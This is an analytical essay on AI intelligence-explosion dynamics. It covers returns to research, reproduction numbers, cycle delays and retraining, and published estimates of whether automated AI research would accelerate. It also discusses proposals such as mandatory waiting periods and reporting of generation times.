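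Researchers can also estimate r before AI does any research, using data from years in which people did the work. When labour and software both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of labour (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024, *Estimating Idea Production*). Estimates so far fall on both sides of 1 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*).

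Using those estimates for AI assumes that r will stay the same when machines take over the research. Forethought defends a constant r partly by pointing to products such as solar panels and transistors, whose costs have fallen for several decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This evidence is indirect because it concerns manufacturing more than research. Forethought lists a constant r among the assumptions most likely to undermine its conclusions.

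### Two worked cases

This example assumes that λ is 1, so twice the labour does twice the research in the same time, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. If β is 0.8, then r is 1.25. Each doubling needs 1.74 times as much research as the last, but twice as much labour is available, so it takes 1.74/2, or about 0.87 times as long. If β is 1.25, then r is 0.8. Each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the last, so even with twice the labour it takes about 1.19 times as long.

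| | r = 1.25 (β = 0.8) | r = 0.8 (β = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |
| 3rd doubling | 4.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 5th doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 28.5 months |
| First ten together | about 3 years | about 12 years |
| All later doublings included | about 46 months | no limit |

The two cases are hard to tell apart after a year, when software has improved roughly fourfold in both. After three years, the difference is very large.

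With r at 1.25, the doubling times form the series 1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 times the first doubling. The same formula gives the total number of neutrons in a subcritical pile, but here the terms are lengths of time, so infinitely many doublings fit into 46 months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this hyperbolic growth and says it is plausible enough that developers should prepare for it. No real system would reach infinity, so the model must stop applying before the 46 months are up, and any fixed delay in the loop would change the curve before then.

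Whether doublings get shorter depends on r, but how much they shorten depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, then r is still 1.25, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 15 times as long as the first doubling. Two research fields with the same r could therefore accelerate at quite different rates.

### Progress below the threshold

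When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate of software rises over time, whereas k above 1 in a pile means only that the reaction grows. When r is below 1, software still improves without limit in Jones's law, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

Feedback below the threshold can still matter a great deal. With β at 1.25, a fixed human staff would make software efficiency grow as time to the power 0.8, so ten times as long would yield roughly six times the efficiency. With AI doing the research, the power is 4 in the long run, and ten times as long would yield 10,000 times the efficiency. The feedback multiplies the exponent by 1/(1 − r), which is five here, just as a subcritical pile multiplies neutrons by 1/(1 − k).

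The resemblance also holds when an outside source drives the process. Suppose r is 0.8 and computing power doubles every year. The added computing power runs more AI researchers, who produce 0.8 doublings of software a year. Those software gains provide more labour, which produces another 0.64 doublings, then 0.51 and so on. Software growth approaches a total of four doublings a year. This growth is fast but steady, and it would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. In this sense r works like k, as long as the quantity being multiplied is the proportional boost to software, which can shrink from one round to the next while the software itself keeps improving.

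Fast progress is poor evidence that the loop is above its threshold. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, which is below the threshold, and software is doubling every month when AI takes over all the research. Progress then slows, with later doublings taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in under a year.

A loop above the threshold can just as easily start slowly. If the first doubling takes one month with r at 0.8 and six months with r at 1.25, the subcritical loop stays ahead for about three years, until both have improved software roughly 4,000-fold. Someone comparing their speeds in the first year would mistake the subcritical loop for the runaway one.

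### Gains that do not reach the next system

The derivation assumes that a 10% improvement in software brings a 10% increase in research labour. In a real laboratory, the increase may be smaller because people still have to check results, experiments have to wait for computers, and a new method may not make it into the next model.

Burtsev's reproduction number allows for such losses. The model measures capability on a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps are equal proportional improvements. The number is

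reproduction number = gain × surviving fraction ÷ hardening rate

The gain is how much an improvement would raise later research productivity if none of it were lost. The surviving fraction is the share that makes it through the development pipeline, and the hardening rate is how quickly further progress gets harder. In Jones's law, a 1% improvement raises productivity by λ% through extra labour and lowers it by β% through harder problems, so the gain is λ and the hardening rate is β. The reproduction number is then r multiplied by the surviving fraction. If r is 1.25, more than 80% must survive for the reproduction number to exceed 1, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If r is below 1, the reproduction number stays below 1 even if everything survives.

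Burtsev counts AI work that fails evaluation among the losses, but a constant failure rate would not move the threshold in Jones's law. If a laboratory always throws away half of its AI's work, it has half as much useful labour, but a 10% improvement in software still raises that labour by 10%. The loop runs more slowly, but its doublings shorten or lengthen in the same ratio as before. A bottleneck lowers the surviving fraction only if it tightens as AI improves. For example, human review becomes a tighter bottleneck if the number of reviewers stays fixed while the amount of work to check keeps growing.

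Cunningham and colleagues reach an equivalent condition from economics. They multiply r by the percentage increase in research effort from a 1% increase in software efficiency, and the product must exceed 1. If people still do much of the work, so that 10% better software raises total research effort by only 5%, r must exceed 2. Experiments can also raise the required r. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for runaway growth if research depends on experiments whose computing needs don't fall as software improves.

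This factor could also be greater than 1. Ord points out that the standard derivation assumes AI only becomes cheaper to run, so the laboratory gets more copies of the same researcher. He calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something like a lower bound, since developers could also make each copy more intelligent. If 10% better software raised research effort by 13%, an r of 0.8 would be just enough to sustain the acceleration. Nobody has a good way to measure how much more research a more intelligent AI would do, so the arguments on both sides lack an important estimate.

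More capable AI also earns more revenue, which buys more computing to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops add to the software loop. If the software loop contributes 0.7 and the revenue loops contribute 0.4, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates even though neither contribution would be enough alone. The revenue loops are slower because someone has to build the chips and data centres.

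A developer could also deliberately take labour out of the loop. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, consider an AI workforce that spends part of its time on other work, such as safety research. Diverting a constant share only delays the acceleration. With λ at 1, moving half the workforce to other projects makes every doubling take twice as long, but if r is above 1, each doubling is still shorter than the last. To stop the acceleration, the share has to grow with capability. If r is 1.25, the developer would need to have 37% of the workforce on other work by the time software is ten times better, and 75% by the time it is a thousand times better. Growth would then continue at a constant percentage rate. This might be hard to keep up, because the developer would have to give up a growing share of an increasingly valuable workforce.

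### Four scenarios for a changing threshold

In Jones's law, r is constant, so a loop above the threshold stays above it. Burtsev lets both the surviving fraction and the hardening rate change as AI improves. The surviving fraction starts at half and rises towards 1. The hardening rate also rises, and becomes infinite at a frontier that represents the limit of the current way of building AI. Burtsev places AGI halfway to that frontier and superintelligence four-fifths of the way, and assumes that an improvement takes six months to affect later research. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to match surveys of experts.

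The four scenarios differ only in the gain. The reproduction numbers in the table follow from Burtsev's formula.

| Scenario | Gain | Reproduction number at the start | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
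| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The dates depend on assumed values, but the weakly supercritical scenario shows that a loop can cross the threshold with little acceleration. AI reaches AGI 11 years sooner than it would without feedback, almost entirely because feedback offsets most of the slowdown in research. While the reproduction number is above 1, the pace of progress changes by only a percent or two. At the AGI level, research still runs at well over 80% of its starting pace, compared with a quarter without feedback. A chart of capability would be close to a straight line, with no visible bend where the loop crossed the threshold.

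More research effort could produce much the same chart without any feedback. In Burtsev's model, doubling the baseline pace of research brings AGI in 12 years, slightly sooner than in the weakly supercritical scenario. Extra money, staff or computing speeds up both discoveries and the exhaustion of easy ideas, but does not change the reproduction number.

The supercritical period ends in every scenario that has one. When supercriticality is weak, it runs from about 11% to 30% of the way to the frontier and ends well before AGI. In the transient takeoff it continues past AGI to about 67%, and in the rapid transition it continues past superintelligence to about 87%. These endings are built into the model, because the hardening rate becomes infinite and must eventually exceed any finite gain. The scenarios therefore show that runaway feedback can be temporary, without establishing that it will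 be.

Cunningham and colleagues give more concrete reasons to expect temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times more efficient cuts total computing to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency, while making it a million times more efficient cuts the total to just over 50%. However strong the feedback in that stage, overall efficiency can't more than double until AI also improves the other stage. Some components also have natural limits. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that figure.

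Their model also separates the ability to improve algorithms from the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. If AI gets rapidly better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, the software loop could accelerate while progress elsewhere does not. A laboratory might then be above the threshold by its own measurements while its customers notice very little.

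### How soon an observer could tell

Real improvements come one at a time and at irregular intervals, which makes it harder to see when the threshold has been crossed. Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve of Jones's law with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each multiplies capability by a fixed amount, and the average wait for the next one depends on how capable the AI already is. The threshold in this model is still r = 1, with runaway growth certain above it and impossible at or below it.

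They then ask how many improvements an observer would need to see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The test assumes an ideal observer who sees each improvement the moment it arrives, knows how often improvements came at the start, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if it were happening. The results below use an r of about 1.39 and an initial pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. The last column shows the average time left before the model reaches infinity.

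| Effect of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time to see them | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer can recognise the acceleration with more than half of the time still left if progress consists of many small steps, but almost too late for the knowledge to be useful if it consists of a few large ones. Outsiders may therefore get less warning than a laboratory's staff, because outsiders mostly see finished models while the staff see the small changes that go into them.

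Acceleration is hardest to detect when r is close to the threshold of 1. For small improvements, halving the distance between r and 1 raises the number of improvements needed to detect it by about 60%. An observer who did not know the starting pace would probably also need about 60% more, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If the observer knows only that r may be above 1, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because the acceleration could always be too slight to detect.

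The direct measurements that Burtsev recommends could help here. A laboratory could estimate the gain by giving some research teams older AI systems and similar teams newer ones, then comparing what they produce. Measuring how fast problems get harder would take longer, because it requires a record of how much effort each successive improvement took.

### Yudkowsky's search for a minimum ability

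In 2013, Yudkowsky instead asked how capable an AI would have to be to set off an intelligence explosion. I. J. Good had started from a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual task, which Yudkowsky thought was far more than necessary.

The lower end of his range was optimising compilers and programs that imitate evolution. Such programs could design a good radio antenna, but nothing close to a spider's brain. The upper end was what he called a "fast parallel von Neumann", an AI with von Neumann's ability that could explore computer science more deeply and widely than any earlier designers of AI. He argued that if that system could not build something better than itself, people could not either. His median estimate lay between the two, and he said it rested mostly on ignorance.

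Yudkowsky expected a threshold below the upper end because he thought intelligence and the amount of searching can substitute for each other. Natural selection has no foresight, but it produced human beings after trying, by one rough estimate, between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms. Engineers try far fewer designs but choose them much better. An AI cleverer than evolution but less clever than a computer scientist might still succeed by making a great many small improvements. Unlike evolution, it could also use each improvement in its next search.

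He also took the opposite possibility seriously. Mice would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. If AI is similar, people will have to do most of the work of improving it until it can match them at computer science.

Jones's law suggests that ability alone doesn't determine whether a system is above the threshold. When AI does all the research and λ and β are constant, the level of A has no effect on whether growth accelerates. If r is 0.8, a system a million times more efficient is still below the threshold, while a modest system can be above it if r is 1.25 and the system can do all the research. Even the fast parallel von Neumann could begin a series of successors, each designing a better one, in which each doubling took longer than the last. Yudkowsky's upper limit allows for this because he made it conditional on an intelligence explosion being possible.

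Ability still matters because it affects how much of a gain survives. An AI that can only tidy up code leaves most research to people, so improving it adds little to the total effort. As it learns to choose experiments and interpret their results, more of each improvement feeds into the next. Yudkowsky's scale runs from mice, with a surviving fraction near zero, to von Neumann, with a fraction near 1. It may therefore be a reasonable guide to when the surviving fraction becomes large, but not to how large it has to be, which is determined by r.

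AI has already moved a long way up the range. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Li and colleagues see results like this as a sign that the feedback loop is becoming more concrete, but not as evidence that it has crossed the threshold. A proof shows what a system can do once, but the threshold depends on whether the system's work speeds up the next advance in AI by more than the loss of easy ideas slows it.

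## How fast can the loop run once it is above the threshold?

A loop above the threshold speeds itself up, but its speed also depends on how long each cycle takes. The worked example with r at 1.25, in which infinitely many doublings fitted into 46 months, assumes that every software improvement adds to the research workforce immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to test an improvement, and often train a new model with it, before it helps find the next one. Ord works out how this delay affects an intelligence explosion.

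### Super-exponential and singular growth

Ord starts from the equation behind most economic models of the subject, in which the rate of change of A is proportional to A raised to some power. When AI does all the research in Jones's law, that power is 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 exactly when r is, but the two values can differ. For example, when λ is 1 and β is 0.8, the power is 1.2 and r is 1.25.

Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising without limit. It is singular if the modeled quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. In this equation, any power above 1 produces both, but the two do not always go together in other models.

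The percentage growth rate can keep rising forever without growth becoming infinite in a finite time. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because researchers benefit slightly from each other's work. Progress, and therefore the growth of A, is then proportional to A × log A. The percentage growth rate rises with log A, but A remains finite on every date.

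Super-exponential growth reaches a singularity only if its doubling times have a finite sum. If the first doubling takes 12 months and the next ones take 12/2, 12/3, 12/4 and so on, the doublings get arbitrarily short, but a million of them take more than 14 years and the total has no upper bound. Growth at a rate proportional to A × log A produces a series of this kind. With r at 1.25, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and the sum is finite. Ord concedes that, in continuous equations, only a narrow range of cases is super-exponential without being singular. The range is much wider when each cycle takes time.

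### Ever larger gains or ever shorter cycles

If each cycle of the loop takes six months and squares the AI's capability, then capability that starts at 2 rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years. Six months later it is 4.3 billion. But only a finite number of these cycles fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite. Ord shows that this is true however quickly the gains grow.

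In a second hypothetical loop, every cycle adds 1 to capability but takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes six months, the second three and the third one and a half. Infinitely many cycles fit into 12 months, so capability passes every finite level within the year. For most of that year, this loop looks much less impressive than the first loop. With 11 days left, it has raised capability only from 2 to 7. To stay on schedule, it would have to complete its twentieth cycle in 30 seconds.

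Ord proves that growth of this stepwise kind is singular only if the cycle times have a finite sum, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, and the gains add up to an unlimited total. Doing better on one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth cycle takes 1/n of a year, growth is not singular, however large the gains. But growth is singular if the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, even when the gains shrink in proportion to 1/n.

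The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early example, which Ord retells in simplified form. AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and the whole infinite series takes four years. For the tenth doubling, they would have about 34 hours to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips.

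In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) started with the cost of computing halving every four years. He expected it to halve every two years once artificial computer scientists had as much capacity as the human ones. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, as much capacity as all human computer scientists had, his equations reached infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget they took 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold lengthened the wait less than fivefold because computing kept getting cheaper. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years of the middle case.

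Fixed cycles change the earlier example considerably. The table shows how many times more efficient the software has become, depending on how often the laboratory puts its improved AI to work as researchers. The value of r (1.25) and the starting pace are the same as before.

| Time elapsed | Improvements used at once | Used every three months | Used every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
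| 2 years | 38 | 17 | 11 |
| 3 years | 1,800 | 140 | 55 |
| 4 years | infinite since month 46 | 3,300 | 430 |
| 5 years | – | 640,000 | 6,500 |

With the delay, growth no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but it is still super-exponential. If each cycle takes six months, software efficiency doubles about 0.75 times in the first cycle and 2.1 times in the tenth. The doubling time can keep falling while the cycle length stays fixed, so a falling doubling time doesn't show that growth is singular.

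### A limit on what more research can do

A laboratory above the threshold might try to go faster by adding researchers or computing. Burtsev finds that the delay limits how much this can achieve. When the reproduction number, R, is above 1, the effect of a small extra improvement grows from cycle to cycle. As research effort increases, the growth rate of that effect approaches

ln(R) ÷ τ

where τ is the time before an improvement comes back as more productive research. If R is 2 and τ is half a year, the limit is about 1.39 a year, which is a doubling every six months. One trip round the loop doubles the effect, and no amount of effort can fit more than two trips into a year.

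Burtsev's equation also shows how quickly the gains from extra research shrink when there is a delay. With the same R and τ, if research moves fast enough for the loss of easy ideas to cut its productivity by a factor of 2.7 a year, the effect of the extra improvement doubles about every 16 months. Ten times as much research shortens the doubling time to seven months. With no delay, the same increase would shorten it from eight months to 25 days.

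This rate applies to the extra improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, rather than to capability itself. Jones's law relates the two. If every gain survives, R equals r, and with a fixed cycle each round eventually brings r times as many doublings as the last. In the six-month column above, the second cycle brings about 9% more doublings than the first, and the tenth about 17% more than the ninth. The increase would eventually settle at 25% per cycle. Capability can therefore grow explosively while the limit holds.

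### Fast and slow loops in AI

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three feedback loops by what AI improves, and gives rough delays for each.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and the tools around a model | About three months to train a leading model; much less to fine-tune one |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the equipment that makes them | Many months to adapt factories and make a stock of new chips |
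| Chip production | The number of chips, using robots that build and run factories | Years to build a factory |

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip design and factory building would come later, because chip designers work at other companies and pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and building factories requires advanced robots.

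In Yudkowsky's terms, the software loop is prompt and the chip-production loop is delayed. But the software loop contains cycles of very different lengths. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, in seconds, while pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes months.

Ord expects the shortest cycles to run out of improvements quickly. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold might get somewhat better, but the model inside it stays the same. In Fermi's pile, prompt neutrons multiplied each delayed one but could not sustain the reaction alone. Quick software changes could similarly get much more out of each new model, while the time needed to produce new models would determine how fast the loop runs.

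The slower loops may be more likely to sustain acceleration. Forethought considers chip technology more likely than software to do so on its own, and chip production more likely still, partly because robots that can build everything robots need could double their own numbers. In one of its scenarios, software and chip design together fall short of the threshold. An explosion begins only when AI and robots can also do the work of building chip factories. AI progress is at first no faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, but it later speeds up until capability doubles in months or less.

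The comparison with the pile fails in one important respect, because nobody can speed up the decay of a fission fragment, but AI could help people build factories faster or train models in less time. A developer in a hurry would start with the quickest loop, then move to the next quickest as the gains ran out, while trying to shorten that loop's delays.

### Training a new model each time

Developers have to train each new generation of AI from scratch, which some sceptics argue would stall a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. In its central estimate, software has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles without retraining, as in the example with r at 1.25. Retraining raises the number to six, because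 the laboratory uses the sixth doubling to train an equally capable model in half the time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

The delay from retraining matters more when progress would otherwise be extremely fast, or when AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have shortened their training runs. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means that it takes two doublings instead of one. In Forethought's simple simulation, retraining with runs that start at 100 days makes progress take about three times as long to reach infinity, for example 16 months instead of 5. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs shorten first or developers find large improvements that need no retraining.

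These calculations assume that training times can shrink without limit, which is why the simulation can still reach infinity. They also assume that a developer can spread a run over enough chips to finish it quickly. They are therefore more useful for the early part of an explosion, when training takes weeks, than for its last stages.

### How long the cycles are now

Epoch AI estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. A developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips and overtake one who started too early. If that trend continued, leading models would reach the nine-month limit around 2027.

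Faster progress would shorten the longest sensible training run. Epoch AI's central figure of 8.6 months is based on the assumption that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and hardware provides 1.35 times as much computing for the same money. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same reasoning would give a limit of about a month. An intelligence explosion would therefore give developers a reason to shorten this part of the cycle.

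Developers already have the computing power to shorten training runs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 90 to 100 days to train. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month. Developers have mostly used the extra computing power to train larger models, so the length of a training run depends partly on whether they choose a better model or an earlier one.

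Release dates are a poor guide to how fast the cycle is running. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Why do AI model releases keep coming?"), counted leading models released during 2026. Anthropic went from one every 46 days in the first half of the year to one every 26 days in the second half up to September, while OpenAI went from one every 46 days to one every 51. Many of these releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of existing models, and the interval between wholly new models barely changed at either company.

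The work behind a model can also begin long before its release. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The cycle could therefore take anywhere from under a month to two years, depending on which steps are counted. With R at 2, Burtsev's limit would range from a doubling every month to a doubling every two years. Neither release dates nor the length of a research programme measures the generation time directly.

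### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to bring cycle times arbitrarily close to zero, because every kind of improvement has steps that take some minimum time. An intelligence explosion might then go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and cycles get shorter, so growth is super-exponential.
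3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at a machine's pace.
4. Improvements run out, and capability levels off.

Suppose every cycle doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one is 10% shorter until cycles reach a minimum of one month. For about nine years, capability would follow a curve that reaches infinity at the end of year ten. Then cycles would stop getting shorter, and capability would double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold a year. A model that predicts a singularity would therefore be accurate until cycles reached their minimum length.

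The third phase's steady exponential growth requires each cycle to multiply capability by the same factor, as well as take the same time. Under Jones's law with a fixed cycle time, that factor stays constant only when r is exactly 1. With r at 1.25, the cycles would stop getting shorter but the gains would keep getting larger, as in the table above. With r below 1, growth would already be slowing. Ord finds a constant factor plausible but allows for other patterns.

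The third phase might also be short. Forethought very roughly estimates that software could become a trillion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits. At one doubling a month, that would take 40 months. Growth could level off much sooner if the AI lacked training data for some skills, or if the current way of building AI had a lower limit.

Growth could be dangerous without being singular or even super-exponential. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. Solomonoff asked readers to imagine a hundredfold speedup, with relativity, cars, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear power and computers all arriving in a single year.

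### Measuring the cycle and lengthening it

A rising growth rate can't show whether growth is singular, meaning that it would become infinite in a finite time. If a measure of capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but would still be finite at every later date. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no finite run of measurements can determine it.

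How fast progress appears also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds. Some measures can also become infinite while a system's abilities remain limited. METR's time horizon, the length of task AI systems can complete reliably, would become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks METR tests. That system could still be poor at other things, such as learning from few examples.

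Ord therefore suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose answers a program can check. Rapidly falling generation times would be a warning that might not show up in capability scores alone, and a firm minimum on those times would be evidence against singular growth.

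In November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict text before later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports the same data for Anthropic in response. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on a general index of capability rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. A regulator who watched only the pretraining cycle would have missed that improvement, which supports Ord's request for separate figures for pretraining and later training.

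Governments or developers could also lengthen the cycle deliberately. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to help build its successor, and compares this delay to a reactor's control rod. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts safety work.

A waiting period is more like delayed neutrons than a control rod, which lowers k. The wait lengthens each cycle without changing the gain per cycle, so a loop above the threshold would stay above it. If R is 2 and the cycle takes six months, adding 60 to 90 days would raise the shortest possible doubling time from six months to eight or nine. Because the rule sets a minimum cycle time, it would prevent singular growth through new models, but it would not cover improvements to the tools around an existing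 model.

Such a rule would also need outside checks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's commentary, objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research under its 14-day rule, and that outsiders cannot confirm the dates of its training runs. Outsiders could not confirm reported generation times either, unless an auditor could see when each run began and when the laboratory first used the resulting model for research.

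## Do measured returns put AI research above the threshold?

The return to research, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. A loop in which AI does all the research speeds up only if r is above 1. Nobody has yet observed such a loop, so researchers estimate r from years when people did almost all the work.

### Dividing progress by effort

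The simplest estimate, from Forethought, covers algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm for problems with large datasets became 28% more efficient each year. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States both grew by about 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4. Forethought puts little weight on this figure, and most programmers never try to improve the algorithms they use.

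Image recognition offers closer evidence. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this rate with growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The table adds other published estimates, several of which Tadepalli (2026) collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

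| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
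| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes it.

These figures count only reductions in the computing or data needed for a fixed task. Forethought argues that the true r is higher. Fine-tuning, better scaffolds and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, might double it again. On this basis, Forethought's best guess in March 2025 was an r between 1 and 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have needed that growth to find better algorithms.

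All of these adjustments are judgements. The last one halves r. Six of the central estimates in the table are above 1, and this adjustment alone would bring five of them below 1. The final range runs from half to twice the threshold, so it gives no reason to favour either side.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats all research labour as interchangeable, so that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of computing. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

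If AI became cheaper to run but learned no new tasks, research would eventually slow to the pace of people working on the tasks that AI could not do. If it learned new tasks without becoming cheaper, the laboratory would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks while new ideas became harder to find.

Suppose a 1% advance in AI technology raises output per unit of computing by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. The two conditions are then

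efficiency returns = λη ÷ β > 1

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β) > 1

σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At 0, extra work does not help, and higher values make the remaining human tasks less of an obstacle. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the most research a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour would rise about sixfold if the human-only share were halved.

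Efficiency returns are essentially r, measured by the cost of running AI rather than training it. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year and that staff at leading laboratories doubles 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives returns of 1.07. The efficiency figure is a weighted average of four sources, and the result depends heavily on which of them is right. Dividing each source's estimate by the same staff growth gives these returns:

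| Evidence on efficiency | Weight | Doublings a year | Returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 1/2 | 1.7 | 1.36 |
| Computing needed to pretrain a language model to a fixed level | 1/6 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| Computing needed for image recognition | 1/6 | 1.3 | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at any scale | 1/6 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

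The last row comes from a study in which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all except a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the model. If most past gains appeared only because models kept growing, progress could slow sharply when they stop, so forecasts that assume fixed hardware may overestimate progress.

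The measure of effort matters just as much. If Tadepalli's calculation included the computing that laboratories use for experiments, research effort would double about 1.66 times a year and returns would fall to 0.8. If it instead used research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grew by only about 23% a year, returns would be about 4.4. The right choice depends on how much people who work elsewhere contribute to the leading laboratories' progress.

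The calculation also assumes steady growth, so its figure is too low if efficiency gains are still speeding up in response to the hiring since late 2022.

### How much research can AI do?

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take people, that a model succeeds at half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software rather than to extra computing. Tadepalli also fits a distribution of research work across short and long tasks, in which each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needed people.

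Together, these figures imply that better software alone shrinks the human-only share by more than two-thirds a year. Capability returns come out at 3.45, far above the threshold.

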